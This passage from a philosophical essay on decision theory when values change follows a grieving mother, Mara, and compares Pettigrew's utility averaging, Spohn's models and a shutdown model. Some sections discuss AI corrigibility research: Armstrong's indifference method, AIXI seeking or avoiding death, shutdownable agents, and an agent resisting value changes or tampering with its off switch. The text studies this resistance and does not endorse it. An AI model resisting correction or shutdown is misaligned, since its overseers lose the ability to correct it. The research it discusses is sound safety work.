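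Pettigrew thinks this would deal with every case if it were true, but he objects that it requires far too many facts about value. Most people accept that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger. It is much less plausible that there is also a fact about whether playing in a band is better than studying physics, and by exactly how much.

### Averaging present and later utilities

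Pettigrew himself treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose members disagree. When you decide for a group, nobody can complain of unfairness if you ask what everyone believes and then rely on your own revised beliefs, since you were all trying to find out the truth, but they can complain if you rely on your own values alone. He therefore recommends using your present probabilities but a weighted average of your different selves' utilities.

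His main example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a conservation officer and becoming a police officer. Conservation work is worth 5 to her now and would still be worth 5 if she took it up. Police work is worth 3 to her now, but the job would make her value conformity more, and it would then be worth 10. If her present utilities have weight w and her later ones 1 − w, she should join the police if

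3w + 10(1 − w) > 5,

which is true when w is below 5/7.

We can work out Mara's choice in the same way. Suppose that after reading about the loss, she would assign a utility of k to giving everything away, 0 to the year off and a lower utility to the schooling. Her present utilities for the first two are −20 and 3.

- Without the trust, she gives everything away: −20w + k(1 − w)
- With the trust, she takes the year off: 3w + 0(1 − w) = 3w

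Leaving the money free is better only if k is greater than 23w/(1 − w).

| Weight on present utilities (w) | k must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 23 |
| 0.75 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 207 |

This comparison doesn't depend on how likely the ship is to be lost, or on how likely her ranking would then be to reverse. The trust affects what happens only if both occur, so a smaller chance of either reduces its advantages and disadvantages by the same proportion.

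The weights could depend on how soon a later self will exist, how much she resembles the present one, or how long the new values last. Suppose we count one self for Mara today and one for each of the following 12 months, and give each self equal weight. If the reversal lasted only three months, ten of the 13 selves would have her present utilities, and k would have to be greater than 77. If it lasted the whole year, only one self would have them, and any k above 1.9 would be enough.

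Pettigrew admits that his method can give different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. In a simplified version of his example, a man assigns a utility of 1 to remaining childless, both now and in five years. He now assigns 2 to adopting a girl called Sophie, whether she turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert. In five years he will be 75% confident that she is one type rather than the other, and he will assign 6 to the type he thinks likelier and −10 to the other. Adopting her will then still be worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−10) = 2 to him. If we average these present and later overall values equally, adopting is worth 2 and he should adopt. If we instead treat "introvert" and "extrovert" as separate outcomes and use his present probabilities, his later guess is as likely to be wrong as right. His later utilities then contribute 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2, so the average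 is 0 and he should not adopt.

His remedy is to describe outcomes finely enough to include everything that any of the selves will care about. The conflict in this example also depends on the man's distrust of his later beliefs. If he expected his later guess to be right 75% of the time, both calculations would give 2.

### Putting the utilities on one scale

A more serious difficulty for Mara is that k has no fixed size. The reversal described earlier gave her new utilities of 10 for giving everything away, 3 for the year off and 0 for the schooling. Subtracting 3 from each makes the year off worth 0 and k equal to 7, so at equal weights she should set up the trust. But the new utilities multiplied by 10 represent the same preferences, and they make k equal to 70, in which case she should not set it up. We need an exchange rate between a unit of her old utility and a unit of her new one,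 and neither utility function contains it.

The decision about the trust at least does not require the two utility scales to have the same zero. Her utilities after the letter would be the same with or without the trust, so adding 100 to all the new ones would raise the expected utility of both options equally. The zero does matter when she decides whether to read the letter, because her utilities will not change if she never hears about the ship. It also matters to Aneri, because only one of her two careers would change her values.

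Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to compare the utilities of different people, and Pettigrew asks whether they would work for different selves. One is to give everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and everyone's best outcome 1. If we apply this to Mara's three acts given the loss, the year off is 1 higher than giving everything away on her old function and 7/10 lower on her new one, so at equal weights the trust wins. But if after the letter she also imagined an outcome worth −13 on the scale where k is 7, the range of her new utilities would grow from 10 to 20. Her wish to give everything away would then count for half as much, and merely imagining something worse should not have that effect.

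John Harsanyi suggested using empathy to compare people's utilities. Someone who knew Ben and Camille well could judge whether it would be better to be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and so put their utilities on a single scale. Mara would have to make such judgments about herself before and after her daughter's death. This is difficult because, as L. A. Paul argues about transformative experiences, the changes that make the comparison necessary also make it hard to imagine the other point of view.

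A third method is to find outcomes whose value has stayed the same. Aneri might think that eating chocolate ice cream is worth as much to her after joining the police as before. Pettigrew argues that this is false of the whole outcome, because once she has joined, that outcome also includes a job she now enjoys. The difference in value between eating chocolate and eating vanilla may have stayed the same, but that gives her earlier and later utility scales only a common unit, not a common zero.

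Mara needs only a common unit to decide about the trust. Suppose drinking tea instead of coffee adds 0.01 to her utility, both now and after the letter. Her present gap of 23 between the year off and giving everything away is 2,300 times as large. If the opposite gap after the letter would be 1,000 times the tea-coffee gap, k is 10, and at equal weights she should set up the trust. In principle, we could find these ratios by offering her gambles, but she would also have to know that grief would leave her preference for tea exactly as strong as before. If grief would halve that preference, k would be 5. Pettigrew thinks that none of the standard methods works in general for changing selves, but that something closely related will.

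### Compensating for the change

Stuart Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* avoids the need for an exchange rate. Armstrong wanted to design an artificial agent that would let people change its values without trying to prevent or encourage the change. He starts from the compensation someone would need to act differently. A donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation, and thinks money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good, should be willing to switch to Oxfam if somebody else gives the Foundation £9 a day in her place. Armstrong applies the same idea to changes of values, but compensates the agent directly in utility.

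If u is the agent's old utility function and u′ its new one, then after the change it maximises

u′ + E(u | no change) − E(u′ | change).

The last two terms are constants, calculated when the change occurs. The first is what the agent would have expected to achieve, as measured by its old values, if it had kept them. The second is what it now expects to achieve, as measured by its new values. Since the expected value of u′ cancels out, the agent expects neither to gain nor to lose from the change.

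For Mara, the first constant is 3 if the ship is lost, because with her old values she would take the year off. The total is then:

- Without the trust: k + 3 − k = 3
- With the trust: 0 + 3 − 0 = 3

She is indifferent to the trust whatever k is. The unit and zero of her new utilities no longer matter either, because changing them changes both u′ and the constant subtracted from it. Armstrong first considered subtracting the expected value of u instead. With that version, if u′ were u − 10, the agent would have resisted a change that made no difference to its behaviour, to avoid losing 10 points.

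With the constants, reading the letter is worth 9.3 to Mara even if she is certain that her ranking will reverse. But she would then give everything away, which she now values at −20. The formula counts the 3 she would have achieved with her old values, although she will not achieve it. Armstrong describes a similar case, in which an agent can do some good now or more good later, as judged by its present values. It waits even if its values will have changed by then, and so it does neither.

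The agent also has no reason to help its future self, even if it could make its new goals easier to achieve with little effort, because the constant would subtract the whole gain. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe one aim of such methods as a "seamless transition" between reward functions, in which the agent acts as if it did not anticipate the change. That may suit an engineer who wants to correct a machine, but Mara does anticipate the change, and to follow the formula she would have to plan as if she did not.

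The formula also does not determine which changes an agent should accept. In a reply to a commenter, Armstrong explains that he would add the constants only for changes that happen in specified ways, such as through certain conversations with certain people, and that the agent would resist other changes. Mara would therefore have to decide whether grief was an acceptable way for her values to change.

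### Two situations with the same decision tree

Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, argues that standard models leave out the information needed for this kind of judgment. They represent the decisions of a person who foresees a change as a tree, with her probabilities and utilities at each point. Economists usually recommend *sophisticated choice*, in which she predicts what she will do later and makes the best choice now given that prediction. Mara does this when she sets up the trust. Another rule is *resolute choice*, in which the person makes a plan now and keeps to it. A resolute Mara would read the letter and take the year off if the ship was lost, without needing a trust, provided she could hold to her decision. Spohn thinks each rule is reasonable in some cases, but that the tree does not show which.

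He supports this with two pairs of stories. In the first story of one pair, a man may have a disease. Treatment is worth 2 if he has it and −2 if he does not, while no treatment is worth −10 if he has it and 2 if he does not. Each possibility has a probability of 0.5, so the expected value of treatment is 0 and that of no treatment is −4. A cheap test has a 50% chance of telling him for certain whether he has the disease, and he should obviously take it.

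In the second story, a man's train leaves at either 8 or 11 in the morning. Going early corresponds to treatment, with the same utilities. If he does not write both times down, there is a 50% chance that by morning he will have forgotten one and feel certain of the other, so he should write them down. According to Spohn, the two stories have the same decision tree, yet the first man should let his beliefs change and the second should not.

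This pair is less convincing than it looks because the test makes the first man certain only of what is true, whereas forgetting makes the second man certain of the wrong time in half the cases. If their present probabilities include this difference, taking the test is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and relying on memory is worth 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −1. Avoiding any change of belief is worth 0 in both stories, so ordinary expected utility gives the right advice.

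The other pair of stories concerns changes in what someone wants, and is closer to Mara's problem. In one, you see a holiday in a glossy brochure and think it well worth €3,000. You can commit to booking it, or sleep on it and perhaps no longer want it in the morning. In the other, you are about to walk down a street where hawkers sell cheap souvenirs you do not want. You can ignore them, or listen and perhaps let them persuade you. In both stories, you can protect your present preference or take a 50% chance of reversing it. Many people would sleep on the holiday but ignore the hawkers.

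Spohn suggests that the tree leaves out whether the person considers her later situation *superior* or *inferior* for making the decision. A night's sleep may improve her judgment, while a persistent salesman may make it worse. He does not think there has to be an objective answer. Someone might have learned to trust her rare moments of excitement more than her sober second thoughts.

Two people with all of Mara's probabilities and utilities could therefore reasonably choose differently. One might set up the trust because she expects grief to confuse her, while the other might leave her savings free because she expects grief to show her how little money matters. In Pettigrew's method, the second could give more weight to her later utilities. But that weight would depend on her opinion of grief, and the method does not determine what that opinion should be. Spohn also admits that he does not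 know how to build such judgments into a general decision rule.

### Preferences about how to decide

*Preference Change* by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), which shares its title with Strohmaier and Messerli's work, replies to Spohn. It replaces the tree with a *CP-net*, a list of preferences, some of which depend on others. A traveller might prefer flying by day to flying at night, and prefer a stopover by day but a direct flight at night. These preferences determine her whole ranking: a day flight with a stopover, a direct day flight, a direct night flight, and last a night flight with a stopover.

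The agent does not need to list every future possibility in advance, because she reasons by default. She draws conclusions from the preferences she has so far and withdraws them if she learns something that conflicts with them. When she acquires a new preference, she gives up as few of the old ones as consistency allows, and if several changes are equally small, she tends to keep the preferences on which others depend. For example, someone who prefers fish to soup and then discovers turmeric can come to prefer soup whenever turmeric is available, and still prefer fish when it is not.

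To deal with the holiday and the hawkers, Cadilhac and colleagues add a preference for being reasonable over being impulsive:

| | Holiday | Hawkers |
|---|---|---|
| How to decide | Reasonably | Reasonably |
| Present preference | Buy | Do not buy |
| What to do, given both | Wait | Do not listen |

The two cases now have different descriptions and lead to different choices. Decision trees attach utilities only to final outcomes, so they cannot represent a preference about what kind of person to be when one decides.

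This shows how to write down the information Spohn found missing, but the last row of the table contains the answers we wanted the model to explain. The model doesn't derive the preference for waiting, or for not listening, from the preference for being reasonable. Mara could write that if she wants to be reasonable and now prefers the year off, she prefers to set up the trust. Someone who thought grief made people wiser could write the opposite, and both lists would be consistent.

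The model has an advantage over decision trees if Mara cannot foresee all her options, since she can add new ones as she thinks of them. But the preference for being reasonable is about how she forms and acts on her other preferences, so it raises the problem Pettigrew found with second-order utilities. The letter might change that preference too. If Mara came to think that acting on grief was the only honest thing to do, she could revise her list consistently, and the new list would count against the trust she had set up the day before.

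## Modelling the agent as shutting down

The trust, Pettigrew's averages and Spohn's superior and inferior situations all involve a later Mara with preferences of her own. The *shutdown model* omits her. In the model, if Mara reads that the ship is lost and her ranking breaks down, she makes no further choices and that branch ends in a fixed outcome. Before the letter comes, she assigns this outcome a value z, using the utilities she has then.

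Mara's table measures how well she uses her savings, so z is the value of what happens to them if nobody decides. If the bank would pay the school anyway, z is 0, the same value as the schooling. If the money would sit unused while fees and bad advisers depleted it, z might be −5.

z need not include her suffering. If she pays the school today and hears of the loss later, she may still break down, but with the money already spent. The breakdown is then equally bad under both plans and cancels out. But if she could avoid ever hearing about the ship, z would also have to include the loss of all her other choices, which would make it much lower.

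### What the letter is worth

Let f* be the act that is best now, and let C be the news that would shut Mara down. The two plans are worth:

- Choosing now: Σ p(E) · EU_E(f*) + p(C) · EU_C(f*)
- Reading first: Σ p(E) · max EU_E(f) + p(C) · z

Here both sums run over everything she might learn except C. Reading first is therefore worthwhile exactly when

Σ p(E) · [max EU_E(f) − EU_E(f*)] ≥ p(C) · [EU_C(f*) − z].

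The left side is what she gains by being able to change her mind after ordinary news. The right side is what she loses if the catastrophic news arrives before she has acted.

For Mara, the left side is 0, because paying the school is already the best act if the ship is safe. The right side is 0.1 × (0 − z), so she should read first only if z is at least 0. With z = −5, reading first is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, while paying the school today is worth 9.0.

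A more informative letter could be worth the risk. Suppose the letter might also say that her daughter has found work abroad and no longer needs much schooling. The 0.9 probability that the ship is safe then splits into 0.6, where the schooling is worth 14, and 0.3, where it is worth 2. The year off is worth 4 in both cases, so the averages are still 10 and 4, as in her table. If her daughter has found work, Mara gains 2 by switching to the year off, so the left side is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. She should now read first if z is at least −6. With z = −5, reading is worth 8.4 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 9.1.

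The model keeps the fixed-utility assumption, since Mara has no later utilities that could differ from her present ones. But it allows information she doesn't pay for to make her worse off in expectation. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a letter that takes away all three acts is not free information in Neth's sense. In the proof, z replaces the maximum over Mara's acts, and it can be lower than the value of f*.

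She may also be unsure whether she would shut down. Suppose that, given C, she would shut down with probability r and otherwise take the year off. Reading first is then worth 9.3 − 0.1 · r · (3 − z). With z = −5, she should leave the letter unopened if r is above 37.5%. For a reversal, the threshold was only about 13%.

Mara could also raise z before she reads by telling the bank to cover her rent and food for a year if the ship is lost and she doesn't contact the bank. If this is as good as arranging the year off herself, z is 3 and reading is worth 9.3 again. A later Mara might resent the trust, but in the shutdown model nobody is left to resent these instructions.

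### Indifference, lack of a ranking and death

A person who has shut down can look indifferent, but indifferent people can still act. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, asked people to choose from 50 lists of gift cards and let them pick as many items from each list as they liked. Someone who picked a whole list could get a random item from it. An indifferent person loses nothing by this, because she does not care which item she gets or who decides. Of the 138 people whose choices he analysed, 98 picked a whole list at least once. He excluded three others who had picked everything every time, because their choices were completely uninformative, though they too had gone through all 50 lists.

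If Mara is indifferent between her acts, expected-utility theory permits her to choose any of them, so flattening does not imply shutdown. Choosing one at random has an expected utility of about −5.7 by her earlier utilities.

Orthodox decision theory needs at least a set of states and a utility function, as *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* points out. A person with no ranking at all has no utility function, so the theory neither permits nor forbids anything they do. They may still act out of habit, as a bereaved woman might when she gets up and feeds the cat. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, remarks that an agent whose motivations were a blank slate would have no motivation to do anything, including learning. That is plausible, by contrast, for a machine that acts only to maximise its utility function.

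Partial gaps in preferences have milder effects. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) discusses a model in which people with incomplete preferences choose the most preferred option if there is one and otherwise put off the decision. If Mara can no longer compare giving everything away with the other two acts, she would take the year off when offered only that or the schooling, but put off deciding when offered all three. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that an observer may be able to tell from a person's choices whether she is indifferent between options or unable to compare them.

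Someone who has died makes no choices, so she does not need a preference ranking. The utilities she had while alive still apply to what happens after her death, and people use such utilities when they write wills.

| Condition after the news | Later utilities | Later acts | What expected-utility theory implies about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | All equal | Yes | Every act is permissible |
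| No ranking | None | Perhaps, from habit or impulse | Nothing |
| Dead | None | None | There is nothing to choose |

The shutdown model treats a living person as if she were in the last row. It is most accurate when she does nothing, and a simplification when she acts without any ranking to guide her.

### Why z has to be on the agent's own scale

The most developed formal treatment of an agent's end comes from work on artificial agents. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. At each step, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses its actions to maximise its expected future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

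The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that it dies, meaning that it observes and does nothing more. They prove that this is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. The zero is implicit in the agent's design, which adds up rewards only for as long as the agent is alive.

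Suppose the agent knows how its environment works and all its rewards lie between 0 and 1. It will avoid any action that is certain to kill it, as long as another action has some chance of reward. If we subtract a constant that makes all the rewards negative, it will instead seek death whenever it can. Subtracting a constant should not change the agent's behaviour, but here it does, because the value of death stays at 0 while all other values fall.

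*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) includes an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but the risky action has a 50% chance of ending the agent's life before it receives the reward. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3, so the agent should play safe. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3. The agent should now take the risk, even though the difference between the two rewards is still 1.

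Mara would make the same mistake if she gave a breakdown the value 0 on whatever scale she happened to be using:

| Mara's scale | Paying the school now | Reading first, with z moved along with the scale | Reading first, with z always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 9 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 20 added to every utility | 29 | 28.5 | 27 |
| 20 subtracted from every utility | −11 | −11.5 | −9 |

If z changes with the scale, reading is worse than paying by 0.5 on every scale. If z stays fixed at 0, reading is as good as paying on the first scale, worse by 2 on the second and better by 2 on the third, where she would open the letter in the hope of breaking down.

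Ramsey's method for measuring utilities lets us determine z relative to two known utilities. Before the letter comes, we ask Mara to suppose that the ship is lost. We then ask her to compare leaving the money alone with a lottery between the year off and giving everything away. If she is indifferent when the chance of the year off is 15/23, then z = (15/23) × 3 + (8/23) × (−20) = −5. If we change the scale, z changes along with the two known utilities.

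Mara might have no preference between stopping and going on. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* proposes training machines this way so that they won't resist being switched off. Such a machine has preferences only between histories in which it is shut down after the same length of time.

This lack of preference cannot be indifference. If the machine were indifferent between each of two short histories and the same long one, it would also have to be indifferent between the two short ones. So its preferences must be incomplete, and it cannot have an ordinary utility function. Thornley (2025) cites two theorems according to which agents that meet some conditions that seem innocuous will rarely lack a preference about when they are shut down. Mara's preferences before the letter are complete, so she needs a z. If they were incomplete, she might be unable to decide whether to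 open the letter.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes an agent that stops producing actions from a world that ends. In Mara's case, only her choices stop. The bank and the school carry on without her, so there is still something for z to measure. The paper also describes an alternative valuation that counts only histories in which the agent lives forever. This doesn't fit Mara, who cares what happens to her savings whether or not she is there to direct them. Under such a rule, she would ignore what happened to them whenever she broke down, much as Finkelstein's frail Optimist ignores the branches on which he dies.

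### Learning the risk by surviving it

To use the model, Mara needs an estimate of r, the chance that the news would shut her down, but her own history is a poor guide. Martin and colleagues show that each time AIXI survives a risk, it gives more weight to the hypothesis that its environment is safe, relative to the hypothesis that describes the danger correctly. Only its own death could be evidence against safety, and it cannot learn from that. In the long run, its estimate of the danger on the path it is taking falls to zero even if the danger is real.

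Suppose Mara is 80% confident that terrible news would shut her down half the time, and 20% confident that it never would. Then r is 0.4, just above the threshold of 3/8, and she should not open the letter. Now suppose she remembers that an earlier bereavement did not shut her down. Her confidence that she is vulnerable should fall from 80% to 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. That lowers r to about 0.33, so she should open the letter.

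This is correct reasoning from her evidence. But if shutdown were permanent, anyone who looked back on her own past would find only bad news she had survived. Someone who had always avoided bad news would learn nothing from her past about whether she could survive it. Martin and colleagues describe a similar agent that never jumps off a cliff and so never finds out whether it could have survived. Mara has better evidence than either, because she can see how other bereaved parents have fared.

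### People who go on acting

People still make choices after catastrophic news, so the model would nearly always be false if it meant that they literally stop choosing. Plenty Coups took up farming, and people who learn that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease plan their retirement.

A defender can reply that the model only marks where expected-utility theory stops applying. An engineer's formula for how far a spring stretches under a weight fails if the weight is too great, and knowing that limit is more useful than having a formula that gives wrong answers beyond it.

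The dispute over AIXI is similar. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death. They suggest that it may instead reflect ignorance, because some of the agent's hypotheses stop yielding predictions even though the world continues. One rule for such cases is to assume the worst possible continuation.

For Mara, that is giving everything away, so she should leave the letter unopened. The rule at least avoids the problem of scale, since the worst outcome shifts with the other utilities. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the worst possible reward is 1 per step, so always taking the risk is worth 4/3 and the agent should take it. The agent should still take it after we subtract 3 from each reward. However, Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance does not by itself justify such pessimism.

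We can find out in advance how much weight a spring will bear, and the theory's defender needs a similar way to find out when an agent will shut down. If we say that Mara has shut down only after she does something the theory did not predict, no behaviour could ever count against the theory. To avoid this, we would have to specify beforehand which news would make her shut down, and ask her for z before she reads the letter.

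Even then, z conceals a good deal. Very different breakdowns can be entered as a single number:

| What happens to the savings if the ship is lost | z | Value of reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's earlier instructions provide a year off | 3 | 9.3 |
| The bank pays the school | 0 | 9.0 |
| Nobody decides, and the money dwindles | −5 | 8.5 |
| Mara, now indifferent, picks an act at random | −5.7 | 8.4 |
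| Her ranking reverses and she gives everything away | −20 | 7.0 |

In the last two rows, Mara has not shut down at all. This does not affect today's decision, because only z enters the sum. But we had to predict her later behaviour to find z, and the model neither helps with that nor explains why she acts as she does. Her sister would want to know whether Mara needs someone to make decisions for her or to stop her from making them, which a z of −5.7 or −20 does not show.

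### A stop that ends

AIXI's death is permanent by definition, but a person may be unable to decide anything for some months and then recover. Suppose Mara's old utilities would return on recovery, and there is a 70% chance that she will recover in time to take the year off. Otherwise, z is −5. The branch is then worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−5) = 0.6, so she should read the letter. She should read it whenever the chance of recovering in time is at least 5/8, as long as the delay itself does no harm.

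If the agent recovers with new utilities, the shutdown model can cover only the period before she recovers. We need one of the re-calibration rules to describe what she does afterwards, and we need to know what she would do under those rules to value those later actions today.

A temporary shutdown may be what an agent should choose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers an artificial agent that chooses between shutting down and carrying on according to which resulting lottery it prefers. If a human asks it to shut down, the request should make it more confident that carrying on could lead to a rare catastrophe. The agent may then have a reason to comply even if it has no intrinsic objection to tampering with its off switch.

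Mara could treat advice from her sister in this way. Suppose they agree before the letter comes that, if the ship is lost, Mara may leave all decisions alone for a year, which is worth −5. If she keeps control, she will take the year off unless her ranking reverses. If the chance of reversal is q, keeping control is worth 3 − 23q, so stopping is better when q is above 8/23, or about 35%. At first she thinks q is 20%. Then her sister, who saw how she behaved after their mother's death, begs her to stop. If this raises q to 50%, Mara should stop. Her choice changes because she has learned something about herself, while her utilities stay the same.

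### Whether the same agent survives

The shutdown model would be literally true if the Mara who wants to give everything away were a different agent. The old agent would have ended, and nobody would need to explain how her utilities changed. Expected-utility theory gives this idea some support, since it describes an agent only by her probabilities and utilities.

If any change in utilities ended an agent, agents would end far too easily. People in Italy who became slightly less patient after an earthquake would each have been replaced by someone else. We would also have to explain why a change in utilities ends an agent when a change in probabilities does not, since both are part of the agent's description.

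Mara's new preferences can depend on her being the same person. If she wants to own nothing because she feels guilty for letting her daughter sail, her guilt makes sense only if she is the person who let her daughter go. A stranger with the same utilities would have nothing to feel guilty about. Mara also still owns the savings and owes her old debts.

If she is the same person, it is harder to justify valuing the branch by her earlier utilities alone. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) studies a person who gathers information with one utility function and then makes a decision with another. It suggests that the earlier function seems the right measure of her welfare if she has given in to temptation, but that the later one seems more appropriate if her circumstances have changed, as with illness or parenthood. Losing a child is more like these changes than like temptation. The shutdown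 model gives no weight to Mara's later utilities because it does not include any. This is reasonable if she stops choosing, but if she carries on with new wishes, the model leaves them out even though she has to live with the results.

It seems best to distinguish the person from the agent in the theory's sense. The agent lasts as long as one set of basic desires can guide a plan. The letter may end Mara's plan, and so the agent, while she continues as a person. If she later forms a new ranking, expected-utility theory can apply to her again.

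On this view, the shutdown model and re-calibration can both apply to the same person. Before the letter, Mara assigns z to the branch in which her plan would end. After it, she acts on whatever new utilities she has. Both calculations must still be consistent with the same facts. If her new utilities would lead her to give everything away, z has to be −20.
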